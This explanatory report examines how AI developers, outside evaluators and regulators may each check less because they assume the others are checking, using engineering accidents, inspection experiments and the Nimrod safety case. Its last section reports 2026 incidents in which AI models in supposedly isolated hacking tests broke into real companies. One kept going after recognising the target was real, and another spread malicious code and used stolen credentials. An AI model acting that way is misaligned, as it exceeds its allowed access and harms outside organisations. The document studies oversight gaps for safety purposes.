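# Mutual deference among AI developers, third-party evaluators and regulators

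## What does it mean for AI overseers to defer to one another?

Mutual deference occurs when each of several overseers checks less, or acts on less of what it finds, because it assumes that another overseer is the effective check. It could arise in advanced artificial intelligence because several parties check the same models. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, test them first. Outside organisations and government institutes test some of them again, and public authorities with legal powers form the last layer. Aviation and the chemical industry also layer their defences so that one layer can catch what another misses. But when there is more than one overseer, each may leave the same danger to the others.

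### The four parties

A developer's internal safety team tests a model and either advises on whether to release it or makes that decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes this work in two stages. First, the team tests for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological or nuclear weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and the team judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, the model, the software around it and the ways people use it keep changing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks.

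An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer, such as METR or Apollo Research, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. Before release, the evaluator works at the developer's invitation and may repeat the developer's tests, apply its own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. After release, an evaluator can test the public product like any other customer.

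Government safety institutes test AI models but generally have no power to license or forbid them. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements are voluntary. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The British institute is better funded but also lacks direct regulatory powers.

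A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Who holds such power over AI can be unclear until somebody uses it. In early June 2026, the American congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong (quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). Within weeks, and days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the Commerce Department used export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using it and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer reports that its results had little influence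 on the decision.

A developer can always hold back its own model, and a regulator can sometimes force it to. External evaluators and government institutes have to persuade the developer or the regulator to act.

### What deference is, and three things it resembles

An overseer defers when it checks less, or acts on less, because it expects another overseer to do so. An overseer that skips a test because it lacks money, staff or access leaves a gap, but it has not deferred to anyone. To establish deference, one would have to show that the overseer would have checked more, or acted on more, if it had known that nobody else would. Deference is mutual only if it runs in more than one direction. If a regulator relies on a developer that tests everything regardless, the deference is one-way and a real check still exists.

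Justified reliance on a specialist looks similar to deference from outside. A developer may lack the classified knowledge needed to test a model on nuclear weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can particularly help in highly specialised and classified fields. Leaving those tests to a government laboratory is a sensible division of labour if the developer finds out which tests the laboratory ran and on which version of the model, and reads the results. It becomes deference when the developer no longer knows what the laboratory did and guesses instead.

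How much an overseer relies on another party's evidence depends on what information it has access to. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by the assurance they give, and at the lower grades the auditor relies more heavily on information from the company. Such an auditor can still question the company as rigorously as the documents allow and state plainly what it took on trust. The danger is that readers come to believe the auditor checked claims it only accepted.

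An overseer can also simply make a mistake. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands during a restart. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, re-examines the case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Everyone believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid that warmed the reactor, would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The operators were wrong about the chemistry, and they would have made the same mistake with or without other overseers.

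The government's role at Moerdijk is harder to classify. Dutch inspectors confirmed that the company had the right documented procedures, made a few spot checks, and otherwise left it to find its own shortcomings. Leveson attributes this at least partly to limited resources. We cannot tell from the outcome alone whether an inspector trusted the company or had no time to do anything else, and most of the evidence about AI has the same problem.

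### Accidents as failures of control

The idea that overseers can fail together because of their beliefs about one another fits within system safety theory. Leveson set out her version, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Older models describe an accident as a chain of events, usually including a broken part or a human slip. Leveson objects that in many modern accidents every component works as its designers intended, and the loss comes from how the components interact. At Moerdijk, the pressure relief valves and the automatic protection system worked as designed. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when "controllers", the people, organisations and devices responsible for keeping a process within safe limits, fail to enforce those limits.

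A controller needs four things, a list that Leveson takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby:

- a goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees;
- a means of acting on the process, such as a heater;
- a process model, meaning a representation of the state of the process and of how it changes;
- feedback, such as a thermometer reading, to keep the model up to date.

A thermostat needs a process model of only one or two variables. The head of an oil company needs a much larger one that includes the condition of refineries he or she seldom visits. AI overseers are unevenly equipped to maintain such a model and act on it. A government institute can get excellent feedback by testing the AI model itself, yet have almost no power to act. A regulator may have strong powers but know little beyond what it reads in reports.

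When several controllers share a process, each needs accurate beliefs about the others as well as about the process. Leveson counts a controller's model of the process as correct only if it agrees with both the actual state of the process and the models the other controllers are using. Bad feedback can cause errors in either part. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she describes several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and saw a signal that it had, but the wiring registered only that power had reached the valve. A safety report's statement that outsiders have reviewed an AI model can mislead in the same way if readers take it to mean that the reviewers examined a particular danger.

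Leveson draws on the psychologist Jacques Leplat to identify where such beliefs go wrong. In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same process. In a boundary area, each controls its own process, and duties are often poorly defined where the two processes meet. Leplat described a steelworks where a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. In his study of the steel industry, 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened where departments worked side by side, though such areas were a small share of the whole. That figure covers conflicting actions as well as neglected ones, and it does not measure how often AI overseers fail in this way.

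The nearest engineering precedent is the loss of a Milstar military satellite in April 1999. Somebody entered a constant in the rocket's flight software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The rocket's upper stage lost control of its roll and left the satellite, worth about 800 million dollars, in a useless orbit. The project had a prime contractor with its own quality staff, a separate company to verify the software independently, another for independent monitoring, and a government office for oversight. None of them had tested the software with the actual file of values for the flight, because each thought another group was doing so. Leveson concludes that redundancy can cause complacency, and that anyone who relies on it should analyse in detail what the redundant checks cover. One accident can show that this happens among competent engineers, but it takes experiments to find out whether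 people generally check less carefully when others are checking too.

Safety researchers have recently begun to use these tools on AI. For example, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies STPA, a hazard analysis method built on STAMP, to advanced models.

### How the assumption takes hold

In Leveson's terms, mutual deference is a fault in the part of each controller's process model that describes the other controllers. It can develop in four steps.

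1. Duties overlap. Two or more overseers have reason to examine the same danger, and nobody has assigned it to one of them by name.
2. The overseers cannot see one another's effort. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Governments can add to the fog. In June 2026 American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it went on testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
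3. Each overseer fills the gap with an assumption. Time is short, the other party is competent, and testing is its job, so it has presumably tested.
4. No message arrives to correct the assumption. The other party does not know that anyone is relying on it and has no reason to write.

The rules for testing can also be secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown. Outside evaluators therefore have little information about what the government will test itself. This secrecy makes it easier to hold a wrong assumption about the government's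 testing, though it does not prove that anyone does.

An overseer that defers to another can do less work, by dropping a test or running a shallower one. It can also do the work, find a problem, and fail to act because it expects another party to do so. This second form is easy to overlook because the files will show a thorough inspection. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, company audits had identified serious risks, but no intervention followed. Leveson lists diffusion of responsibility and authority among the causes, along with complacency and a preference for short-term profit, so deference was at most one of several causes.

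### An invented release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that keeps notes between conversations so that it can resume a project weeks later. One danger is that a user could split the making of a pathogen into dozens of innocent-looking questions, ask them over a month, and use the model's notes to combine the answers. The developer's filter for dangerous biology might miss this because it checks each conversation separately.

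The internal safety team tests the model on biology within single conversations, and the filter holds. Three weeks before launch, another department sends the team the note-keeping feature. The team has time to test the feature for cyberattacks or for biology, but not both. It chooses cyberattacks because it knows that biologists with security clearance at the government institute currently have the model.

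The external evaluator has a contract to test whether the model deceives its users, and ten days to do it. Its staff notice the note-keeping feature and write in their report that they did not assess it for misuse. As most people would, they expect a developer to test its own features.

The institute's biologists spend a month examining the model more deeply than anyone else, but their copy predates the feature. They find that the filter weakens in very long conversations, report this to the developer and recommend further tests of prolonged use, which they cannot require. They assume that the developer will follow up and that the regulator will ask about it if the developer doesn't.

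The internal team reads the finding and, because a month of expert testing produced a recommendation but no alarm, takes this as clearance and leaves the issue for the next version. The regulator then receives a safety report listing three rounds of tests. It could demand the underlying records, but it has few staff and three expert groups seem satisfied, so it doesn't ask for them, and the developer releases the model.

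Every line of that safety report is true. The developer and the institute tested biology, and the developer tested the note-keeping feature, but nobody tested the two together. The internal team deferred in both forms, first by dropping a test and then by shelving a finding. The institute deferred by counting on the regulator to ask, and the regulator deferred by treating three reviews as one complete review. The evaluator did best because it disclosed the limit of its work, though the disclosure could help only if somebody read it and acted on it. One sentence from the institute about which version it had tested could have led the internal team to do more testing.

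### What to look for

Investigators can seldom see each party's reasoning in real cases, so they have to infer deference from its effects. The most direct evidence is that the same checker, given the same task, checks less carefully after learning that someone else will also check. Only an experiment can cleanly isolate this change in effort.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence of deference is mostly in documents. Comparing the scopes of all the evaluations of a model can reveal a danger, a version or a period that none of them covers. A document may cite another party's review as the reason for not testing, or as grounds for release when the reviewer never offered it as such. If a finding reached someone with the power to act but led to neither a change nor a recorded refusal, that suggests the second form. After an accident, the accounts of those involved may show that each thought another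 party was responsible for a particular safeguard. Such accounts can be examined in the case of the failed isolation of AI cyber tests in 2026.

A gap in coverage is weak evidence of deference unless something also shows what the parties believed about one another. Evidence against deference includes an overseer asking another exactly what it tested, repeating a test that the other has already passed, or pressing a finding after the developer has declared the matter closed.

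## Do checkers relax when others are checking too?

In laboratory experiments, people who check after a reliable colleague are sometimes less careful than people who work alone, though two checkers still tend to catch more than one does. Simple arithmetic shows how much checkers can relax before layered checks stop helping. It also suggests that checkers' reliance on the same evidence can be a bigger problem than their lack of effort.

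### The arithmetic of layered checks

If three evaluations each miss 10 per cent of the dangers in a model, together they miss only 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), provided they are independent. They are independent if, when one misses a danger, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it.

Suppose three evaluators each relax because the other two are also testing. If each misses a fraction m of the dangers, all three together miss m³. One careful evaluator would miss 10 per cent, so the three relaxed evaluators do better as long as each misses less than about 46 per cent. With two evaluators, the joint miss rate is m² and the break-even point is about 32 per cent.

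The calculation changes if some dangers are invisible to everyone. Suppose all three evaluators see only the evidence that the developer gives them, and 5 per cent of dangers leave no trace in it. Their joint miss rate can't fall below 5 per cent, however hard they work. The table compares the two problems, using rates invented for illustration.

| What each check misses | Missed by two checks together | Missed by three checks together |
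|---|---|---|
| 10%, all independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20%, all independent | 4% | 0.8% |
| 30%, all independent | 9% | 2.7% |
| 10%, including a 5% blind spot common to all | 5.3% | 5.01% |
| 30%, including a 5% blind spot common to all | 11.6% | 6.7% |

Three careful evaluators who share a blind spot covering 5 per cent of dangers miss nearly twice as many dangers as three relaxed evaluators without one. Without the blind spot, each evaluator would have to miss about 37 per cent of dangers for the group to miss as many. Even a 1 per cent blind spot does as much harm as a rise in every evaluator's miss rate from 10 to 22 per cent. Relaxation and shared blind spots also compound each other. Two relaxed evaluators who share the 5 per cent blind spot miss more dangers than one careful evaluator working alone.

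Deference can create a common blind spot. If an outside evaluator accepts the developer's results on biological weapons instead of running its own tests, it saves effort but also misses whatever the developer's tests could not detect. Rereading the developer's report more carefully would not help much, and the evaluator would do better to test the model in a different way or obtain records that the developer had not selected.

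The arithmetic also assumes that a danger is dealt with once anybody finds it, but in AI, someone with the power to change or withhold the model must then act. If a developer sets aside one serious finding in five because it expects the regulator to raise the important ones, and the regulator doesn't, about 20 per cent of dangers remain even when three evaluations find almost all of them. Adding a fourth evaluation would barely change that figure.

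### Inspectors who follow another inspector

In psychology, social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises an earlier meta-analysis, which found that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well, and when team members duplicate one another's work. Redundant safety checks duplicate work by design, and good ones also involve a co-worker who performs well.

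Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technische Universität Berlin, has run several experiments on loafing among inspectors. Her *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) examined pairs of people cross-checking an automated system. According to its subtitle, four eyes don't see more than two if everyone turns a blind eye. Cymek and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that loafing occurs even in teams of two.

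In 2022 Cymek and Manzey had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see that the first made almost no errors. Over time, the second person checked less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

A second inspector's effort seems to depend heavily on whether they can see the first inspector's results. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) reviews experiments that tested this while participants also had other tasks to do. Second inspectors put in less effort when they could see the results of a highly reliable first inspector, but not when those results were hidden. In both cases the team still did better than one person alone. The paper's own experiments removed the other tasks and asked people to search simulated mammograms. When the second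 inspector couldn't see the first one's results, neither inspector put in less effort or found fewer targets.

In the laboratory, hiding the first inspector's results helped keep up the second inspector's effort, which complicates the idea that deference grows because overseers cannot see one another's work. The likely explanation is that knowing a colleague's results has a different effect from knowing what the colleague checked. An inspector may relax after learning that a colleague passed an item, but has a reason to look for other defects if told that the colleague looked only for scratches. AI overseers may well know that a model passed someone's tests without knowing what the tests covered, so they have a reason to relax and cannot tell what still needs checking. The experiments did not vary the two kinds of information separately, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

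The 2023 study replaced the first human inspector with a robot. Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Software blurred each image except for a small square that the student moved with a mouse, which let the researchers record how much of the board each student uncovered and for how long. Some students worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot arm appeared to have already marked the defects, and were told to find anything it had missed. The robot had no software for recognising defects, and the researchers had chosen its marks in advance.

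For the first three-quarters of the session, Panda's marks were perfect. In the last quarter it left five defects unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, missing about 15 per cent, while students working after Panda found 3.3, missing about 34 per cent.

The students who followed Panda appeared to work as hard as the others. Both groups uncovered roughly 90 per cent of each image and spent similar amounts of time on it, about 19 seconds at the start and 11 by the end. Both also said they tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. They compare this with a study in which most airline pilots looked at the display of the active flight mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

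If the same thing happens to professional evaluators, counting hours worked or tests run will not detect it. Planting known faults and counting how many the evaluators find, as the experiment did, would be more informative.

The evidence for this result is not overwhelming. The sample was small, and each student had only five chances to find a missed defect. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, since the test statistic of −1.83 would give about 0.07 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference and registered the study in advance.

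It is also unclear whether deference was the cause. By the last quarter, the students working with Panda had searched 240 boards without finding a defect it had missed. They had good reason to expect nothing on the next one, and people may become less alert when they look for something that never appears. The marks could also have drawn their eyes away from the rest of the board. To isolate deference, an experiment would have to give both groups identical boards and tell only one group that another inspector was checking them.

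Even so, the human inspectors were useful. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its correct marks in place, the robot and human together found about 94, so the second check caught roughly three defects that Panda had missed. It would have caught roughly four if the second inspectors had been as alert as the students working alone, who found about 80 per cent of the defects.

Other studies have found no loafing in people's performance. In a 2020 experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, participants filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with another person or with a robot. Speed and accuracy did not differ across the three conditions, although those who worked with the robot tended to report the least effort. The experimenters thought that their measures might have been too coarse, or that participants might not have felt part of a team. People often do simple,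 familiar tasks better when others are present, and they may work harder when they want to outperform a colleague whose results they can compare with their own.

Together, the experiments support the claim that a second inspector who can see that the first is nearly always right tends to catch fewer of the first's rare mistakes. There is less evidence that the first inspector relaxes because a second will follow, which mutual deference also requires.

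### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer a test of double-checking among trained professionals. Many require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving certain high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports a classic comparison of single and double checking, which found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines given when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did.

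That is a reduction of about 29 per cent, and the researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. If the first nurse was as careful as a nurse working alone, the second missed about 71 per cent of the errors the first had left. An independent check that missed only 10 per cent would have reduced the errors to about 0.3 per 1,000. We can't tell from the comparison whether the first nurse relaxed, the second nurse relaxed, or both made the same mistakes because they read the same unclear label.

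Later evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* credits double-checking with a 30 per cent lower risk of missed doses, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* goes beyond the evidence in interpreting that review, by Koyama and colleagues, as showing that double-checking by nurses is not effective. Most of the studies reviewed either did not define an independent double-check or did not record how often nurses carried one out. Nurses may have skipped the procedure, so these studies provide little evidence of how well it works.

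Nurses do seem to skip much of the double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 hospital simulation, nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians did fairly well at spotting errors and avoiding hazards, scoring a median of six out of eight. But they performed a median of only one of the double-check's seven items. Nearly half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 per cent completed any of the other six. If a hospital had recorded these double-checks as done, its records would have been wrong about most of the items.

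*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, identifies several reasons why nurses don't follow the procedure, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. None of these is deference. Some nurses also consider the double-check unnecessary or the risk low. That could be deference if they think so because they trust their colleague, but they may just know the drug well.

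The same review distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms an answer the first has already given. Priming resembles the laboratory condition in which the second inspector can see the first one's marks. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator who reads the developer's conclusion that a model is safe before deciding what to test.

The hospital evidence shows that a second check can be far less effective than one would calculate, but it doesn't establish that deference is the main reason.

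### The Nimrod safety case

Deference may work differently in organisations, where managers decide what to check and contracts define who is responsible. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make nuclear plants less secure, partly because guards may shirk when they expect others to do the job. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

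A British inquiry into an air accident describes in more detail how organisations come to rely on one another. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, said that the fire began in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

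The UK government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The first two installed and extended ducts that carried hot air through a compartment next to a fuel tank. The third gave the aircraft a permanent ability to refuel in flight, and an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel.

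The Ministry of Defence had a chance to find the problem before the accident. Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an aircraft is safe enough for its intended use. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, which included identifying and assessing hazards. The ministry project team responsible for supporting the Nimrod fleet managed the work and completed the third phase. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that with proper care the three organisations would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

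BAE Systems planned the work poorly and rushed it. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", often adding only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the hot-air duct, was left both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the work, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained undone.

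Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". The team had put a relatively junior person in charge with too little supervision, and it signed off BAE Systems' work without reading the reports carefully or checking the work in any other way. It then had to judge the remaining hazards itself, and it classified the fire risk from the duct as "Tolerable", which in Haddon-Cave's view it plainly was not.

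QinetiQ's job was to provide an independent view, but it never clarified what that involved. The representative it sent to the critical handover meeting was inadequately briefed and asked no searching questions. QinetiQ then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the inquiry found that QinetiQ's task manager had either signed off reports he hadn't read or approved others doing so.

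The safety case had nominally passed through a manufacturer, a government customer and an independent adviser, but the adviser's check added nothing. A check that nobody carries out has a miss rate of 100 per cent, so multiplying by it leaves the combined miss rate unchanged. The three organisations could probably have discovered that the work was incomplete without better evidence, by reading BAE Systems' reports carefully.

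The parties' beliefs about one another only partly fit the definition of mutual deference. The project team and QinetiQ both came to believe BAE Systems had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave says the handover gave them a false sense of security. QinetiQ's signature may then have made the project team more confident. This is good evidence that two overseers relied on a third.

BAE Systems, by contrast, knew that it had left hazards open. It might have expected the ministry to do the further work it recommended, but Haddon-Cave's finding of deliberate concealment makes that explanation hard to accept. A company that hides unfinished work from its reviewers is not deferring to them, so the Nimrod case looks more like one-way deference combined with deception than like three parties trusting one another equally.

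The Nimrod had flown for some 30 years, and those involved also widely assumed that it was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In his speech to the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference, Haddon-Cave added that the fleet's history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. A shared belief of this kind would weaken the checks even if no overseer thought about the others. Another adviser who believed the same thing would not have corrected it.

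The project team was also under heavy pressure. The Nimrod Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years while operations in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the fleet. In 1998 a review team warned about low staffing and falling experience, but its concerns were dismissed at a meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and allowed full airworthiness audits to lapse. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of the project team's leaders but did not excuse them. A better-funded team might have read the reports even if it trusted the manufacturer completely.

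The companies did not fully accept the inquiry's account. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying the cause of the accident would never be finally determined. QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the report. But doubts about how the fire started do not affect the findings about who read which documents.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house and make them shorter and more focused. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, regulations now require the people accountable for a military aircraft's risk to life to show in a safety case how they manage that risk. But the manual acknowledges that safety cases had too often become stores of evidence with no coherent argument connecting the evidence. A safety case can keep growing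 while nobody takes responsibility for deciding whether the aircraft is safe.

### From pairs to organisations

The students in the circuit board study worked for about 90 minutes, received no feedback and earned course credits. AI evaluators work for days or weeks, often under their organisation's name, and may lose clients or public trust if they miss something serious. People loaf less when others can identify and judge their individual contributions, so evaluators who publish their own findings should loaf less than the students did. That protection disappears if a developer merges several parties' results into one statement that outsiders have tested the model.

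Organisations can also defer in ways that the experiments don't capture. An inspector in a laboratory can only pay less attention to the boards in front of her, but a manager can drop a whole category of tests from the plan because another organisation seems to be covering it and the money would be useful elsewhere. This deliberate decision, made before testing begins, could have a much larger effect than a lapse in attention. It is also easier to detect, because the manager may have to write down a reason.

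If a contract assigns a particular danger to a named evaluator, the evaluator has less reason to believe that somebody else is responsible for it. But a contract can also give each party a good excuse to ignore anything outside its scope. Lawyers may discourage an evaluator from commenting on anything the client did not ask about, or a developer from putting in writing that it relied on an outsider. QinetiQ had a formal role as independent adviser, but nobody had settled what it was supposed to check.

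A second check can also add more in AI evaluation than in circuit board inspection. The students looked for the same three kinds of defect as the robot, whereas outside evaluators often bring different methods and specialist knowledge. If those methods reveal dangers that the developer's tests can't, outsiders add a great deal even when they rely on the developer for everything else. They add much less if they repeat the developer's tests on the same version of the model.

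The Nimrod inquiry shows that an independent adviser approved reports it had not read, even though professional reputations, contracts and lives were at stake. The inquiry can't show how common this is. Haddon-Cave investigated the safety case because an aircraft had crashed, and cases in which an adviser reads the reports, finds the open hazard and has it fixed don't lead to public inquiries.

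## What did the failed isolation of AI cyber tests in 2026 show?

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during tests that their developers believed were cut off from the internet. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees according to The Indian Express, had built the test environments. Both Irregular and the developers could have noticed the open connection, but neither did for months. Mutual deference would explain this, but so would simpler causes, and the companies have not published the evidence needed to tell which explanation is right.

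### What happened in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Developers switch off some safeguards for these exercises to learn what a model can do without them. That leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact they could reach the internet, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, a run being one attempt at one exercise, and found three incidents in six of them:

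- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run it recognised at some point that the company was real, and it carried on.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
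- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Other developers had similar trouble. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model exploited a real website with the same name as its fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta said its models had breached another organisation in a similar way, and promised a full retrospective. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026) notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, but that alone doesn't show a Google model reached a real organisation.

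### Who found out, and when

Routine checks at Anthropic and Irregular did not find the problem. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs of internet access. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it was initially able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

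On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models. Anthropic made its public disclosure on 30 July, and OpenAI made its own on 4 August. Meta's disclosure came at about the same time as OpenAI's, and an Irregular spokesperson told the BBC that it concerned the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had described the week before.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, which record what each model reasoned and did, but the search missed a set from other tests with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator Anthropic had asked to investigate. They included the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

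### How the companies explained it

Anthropic wrote in July that internet access was available because of "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It also wrote that a misconfiguration had left the machines online without either company knowing. These two statements don't fit together well. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas about how the environment was supposed to work, but if both thought it was sealed, they shared the same mistaken belief.

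OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration and did not mention a misunderstanding. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta did the same. On this account, Irregular made a technical mistake in an environment it ran.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published later in August, gives several reasons. Irregular had unintentionally made internet access available, though it argued that controlled access is sometimes necessary because real attackers use the internet. It normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real business, but this time it missed a little-known website. Customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each assessment involves thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also promised to work with customers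 on a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions, to prevent "future misunderstandings".

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an anonymous person familiar with the matter who gave a different account. This person said the environments had internet access on purpose, to make the tests realistic, but the companies "hadn't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards, leaving it unclear how each expected the tests to run. The source may have had an interest in spreading the blame, and the account contradicts Anthropic's statement that neither company knew about the internet access. If the account is correct, at least one person at Irregular knew about the connection while Anthropic was telling its models that there was none.

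Security experts criticised Irregular's account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the company did not say how many incidents there were, instead using words such as "several" and "a handful". Irregular argued that all the public disclosures concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also criticised the account for not giving dates or naming the people responsible for the fixes.

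Irregular's claim that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. One faulty exercise could be a one-time mistake, but several exercises with open connections over several months suggest that nobody was regularly checking whether the environments were isolated.

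Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It presented this as part of a blameless review, which looks for causes without assigning fault. This approach may help a company make repairs quickly, but it does not establish which company had been responsible for which check.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

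### Who was responsible for each safeguard?

In Leveson's terms, the developer and Irregular were two controllers of one process. They had at least four duties between them: to verify that the environment was isolated, to tell the model the truth about it, to watch the logs, and to stop a run that went wrong. The published accounts give the most detail about Anthropic.

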